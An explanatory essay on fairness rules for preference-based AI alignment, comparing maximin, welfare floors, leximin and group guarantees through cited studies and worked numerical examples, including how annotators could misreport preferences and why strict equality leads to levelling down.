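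Some annotators did worse than the coin-toss level when the system maximised the total, when it learned from pooled preferences, and when it followed random annotators. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level. Mean welfare fell as the floor rose, and a few people accounted for the loss. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed one of the people held at the floor, everyone else's welfare rose.

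An extreme case shows how a floor can let very few people greatly reduce what everyone else gains. Suppose 999 people have identical preferences and one person has exactly the opposite preferences, so he loses whatever they gain. Maximising the total gives the 999 everything they want. With a floor at the coin-toss level, the system can do no better for them than a coin toss, so nobody gains anything. If the floor instead lets each person fall below that level by 5% of the most they could gain, the 999 get only 5% of what they could have had. Real preferences differ along many dimensions and conflict less directly, but a modest-sounding floor can still give one person something close to a veto.

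Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" constraint, under which people accept a personal loss if society gains enough from it. If the rule lets a person lose up to one and a half times the average gain, the lone dissenter can no longer block the other 999, but he also no longer has a guaranteed minimum.

The calculations are good evidence about the trade-off between the floor and the total, but weaker evidence about which individuals cause it. The researchers had about 57 comparisons per annotator. When they estimated people's effects on one another's welfare separately from two random halves of the data, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some apparent outliers may just have poorly measured preferences. No one deployed these systems, so the results describe estimated preferences, not how satisfied people were.

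### Who counts as the worst off

Maximin has an even more basic problem with outliers, because the scores that a reward model learns have no natural zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all of a group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which answer maximin selects.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Group 1 after subtracting 10 | New lowest |
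|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 8 | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Medium | 6 | 7 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Long | 9 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Maximin selects the medium answer at first. After the subtraction, Group 1 is the worst off whichever answer is selected, so maximin selects Group 1's favourite, the long answer, although Group 2 strongly dislikes it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that a reward that is always the lowest will largely determine the result of max-min training. To prevent this, they subtract from each group's scores a kind of average of the scores that group would give the original model's responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly set everyone's zero at the coin-toss level.

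These adjustments stop an arbitrary number from deciding the outcome, but they also change whom maximin protects. If each person's score is set to zero at what they would get from the original model or a coin toss, the "worst off" person is the one who gains least from the system. That could be a rich, healthy person with unusual tastes, while someone poor and ill who wants the same answers as everybody else would count as well served. Rawls instead judges how well off people are by their share of primary goods.

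If the scores measure how well people's lives go, an outlier may be someone who is badly off under every option. Under maximin, that person's score then determines the outcome, however much everyone else loses, as Harsanyi complained. A floor limits this person's influence if they can reach it, because they lose their extra weight once they are above it.

People may also pretend to be worse off than they are. In the example with a floor of 5, suppose the first person rates every option one unit below its true value. Their reported welfare is then 2 under A and 5 under B, so the system must always choose B to meet the floor. Their true welfare rises from 5 to 6, while the other two people lose a combined 10.

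Someone can gain under maximin, without lying about which answers they prefer, if their benefits look smaller than they are. Suppose a system can divide 10 units of benefit between two people, so maximin gives them 5 each. If the first person's benefits appear to be half their true size, maximin gives her 6.67 and the other person 3.33, because the two amounts then look equal. Inconsistent answers can easily have this effect, because the formula that turns comparisons into scores treats them as a sign of weak preferences. An annotator who answers some questions carelessly could end up with more protection than one who answers them all carefully. Maximising the total instead favours people whose preferences look strong.

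If the system follows a randomly chosen annotator, nobody can do better by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this method produced a total 26% below the highest possible for the language-model responses, and between 16% and 42% below it across the four datasets. It also left some people below the coin-toss level. A developer who expects people to manipulate the system may have to accept less protection for the worst off to get honest answers.

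### Floors that no system can meet

If the first person in the last example had rated every option two units too low, no option would have appeared to reach the floor of 5, and the problem would have had no solution. There is also no solution when reports are honest but the floor is above the max-min value. The theorem about extra weights doesn't help, because it assumes that at least one possible system meets every floor. Leximin avoids this difficulty because it ranks whatever options there are.

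One response is to find the max-min value first and lower the floor to that level. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) instead treat the floor as a target region, where every reward is at least c, and look for the model whose rewards are closest to it. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so the method ranks options as the squared-shortfall rule does. With a floor of 10, it selects C from the five options.

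If c is close to the max-min value, the method also comes close to maximin. Xiong and Singh prove that when there are m rewards and c differs from the max-min value by d, the lowest reward is at most (√m + 1)d below the max-min value. With three rewards and d = 0.1, this bound is about 0.27. If the floor is easy to reach, the developer needs another goal, such as the total, to choose among the models inside the target region, because they are all at a distance of 0.

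The best fallback depends on why the floor is there. If the floor marks the point where people have enough, minimising squared gaps makes sense because it takes account of everyone who falls short. Lowering the floor to the max-min value instead bases everyone's standard on the person who is hardest to help. Among the five options, lowering the floor would select B, which leaves two people 4 units short of the original target of 10.

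### Protecting groups or individuals

MaxMin-RLHF protects groups, and Wojtowicz and colleagues' floors can apply to groups as well as individuals. Averages over a group are easier to estimate than one person's preferences, and a single outlier has less influence on them. But a group's average can pass a floor while some of the people the floor is supposed to protect are below it. If nine members are at 12 and one is at 0, the average is 10.8, which passes a floor of 10.

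In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) offer a guarantee for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Their method learns from one comparison per person and can give different answers to different groups. With enough data, each group's average welfare is at least a certain fraction of what the group would get from the best fixed mix of answers chosen for it alone. The fraction depends on β, a measure of how closely people's choices follow their utilities. It is about 92% if β is 1 and 39% if β is 5. The guarantee is weaker when choices are more reliable, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

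Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the best fixed choice for the worst-served group would have given it 1.08 times the welfare it actually got, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignored groups. The guarantee differs from both maximin and a floor because it gives each group a share of what is possible for that group. If nothing on offer is good for a group's members, they can receive their full share and still be badly off. The guarantee also concerns averages, so it doesn't protect a member whose tastes differ from the rest of the group's.

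Giving people different answers can remove much of the conflict, though. Suppose half the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's preference can give everyone the answer they value at 1. An assistant can vary the style of its answers in this way, but a system that decides which patient gets a kidney can't, because its decision affects everybody who cares about how hospitals allocate organs.

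Averages for smaller groups would hide fewer people, but each group would supply less data. In Brodkey and colleagues' results, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so a developer needs about ten times as many comparisons in total when that group makes up 1% of users as when it makes up 10%. A developer could use floors for groups in training and then check individual results for people who fall far below their group's average.

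### Equality constraints and levelling down

Many methods for making machine learning fair require a system to perform equally well for different groups. Suppose a screening system detects a disease in 90% of the patients who have it in one group and 70% in another. If the developer can't improve the second figure, they can make the two equal only by detecting fewer cases in the first group, until both figures are 70%. Philosophers call this levelling down, because some patients in the first group would miss out on treatment and nobody in the second group would be better off.

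None of these rules requires levelling down. Leximin ranks (70, 90) above (70, 70), and so does a floor of 70 with the total maximised above it. Maximin alone ranks the two equally, so a developer who uses it should add a tie-breaking rule. Levelling down is a strong objection to strict equality as a training constraint when the measure is of a benefit, such as an accurate diagnosis, that one group can have without taking it from the other.

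Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell made this criticism in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), and proposed minimum thresholds that would require developers to raise performance for the groups that a system serves worst. With a threshold of 80%, the screening system fails because it reaches only 70% for the second group, and making it worse for the first group would not fix that. Finding that no available system reaches 80% for both groups would still be useful, because it gives the developer a reason to collect more data on the second group, or to keep the system out of use until it works well enough for that group.
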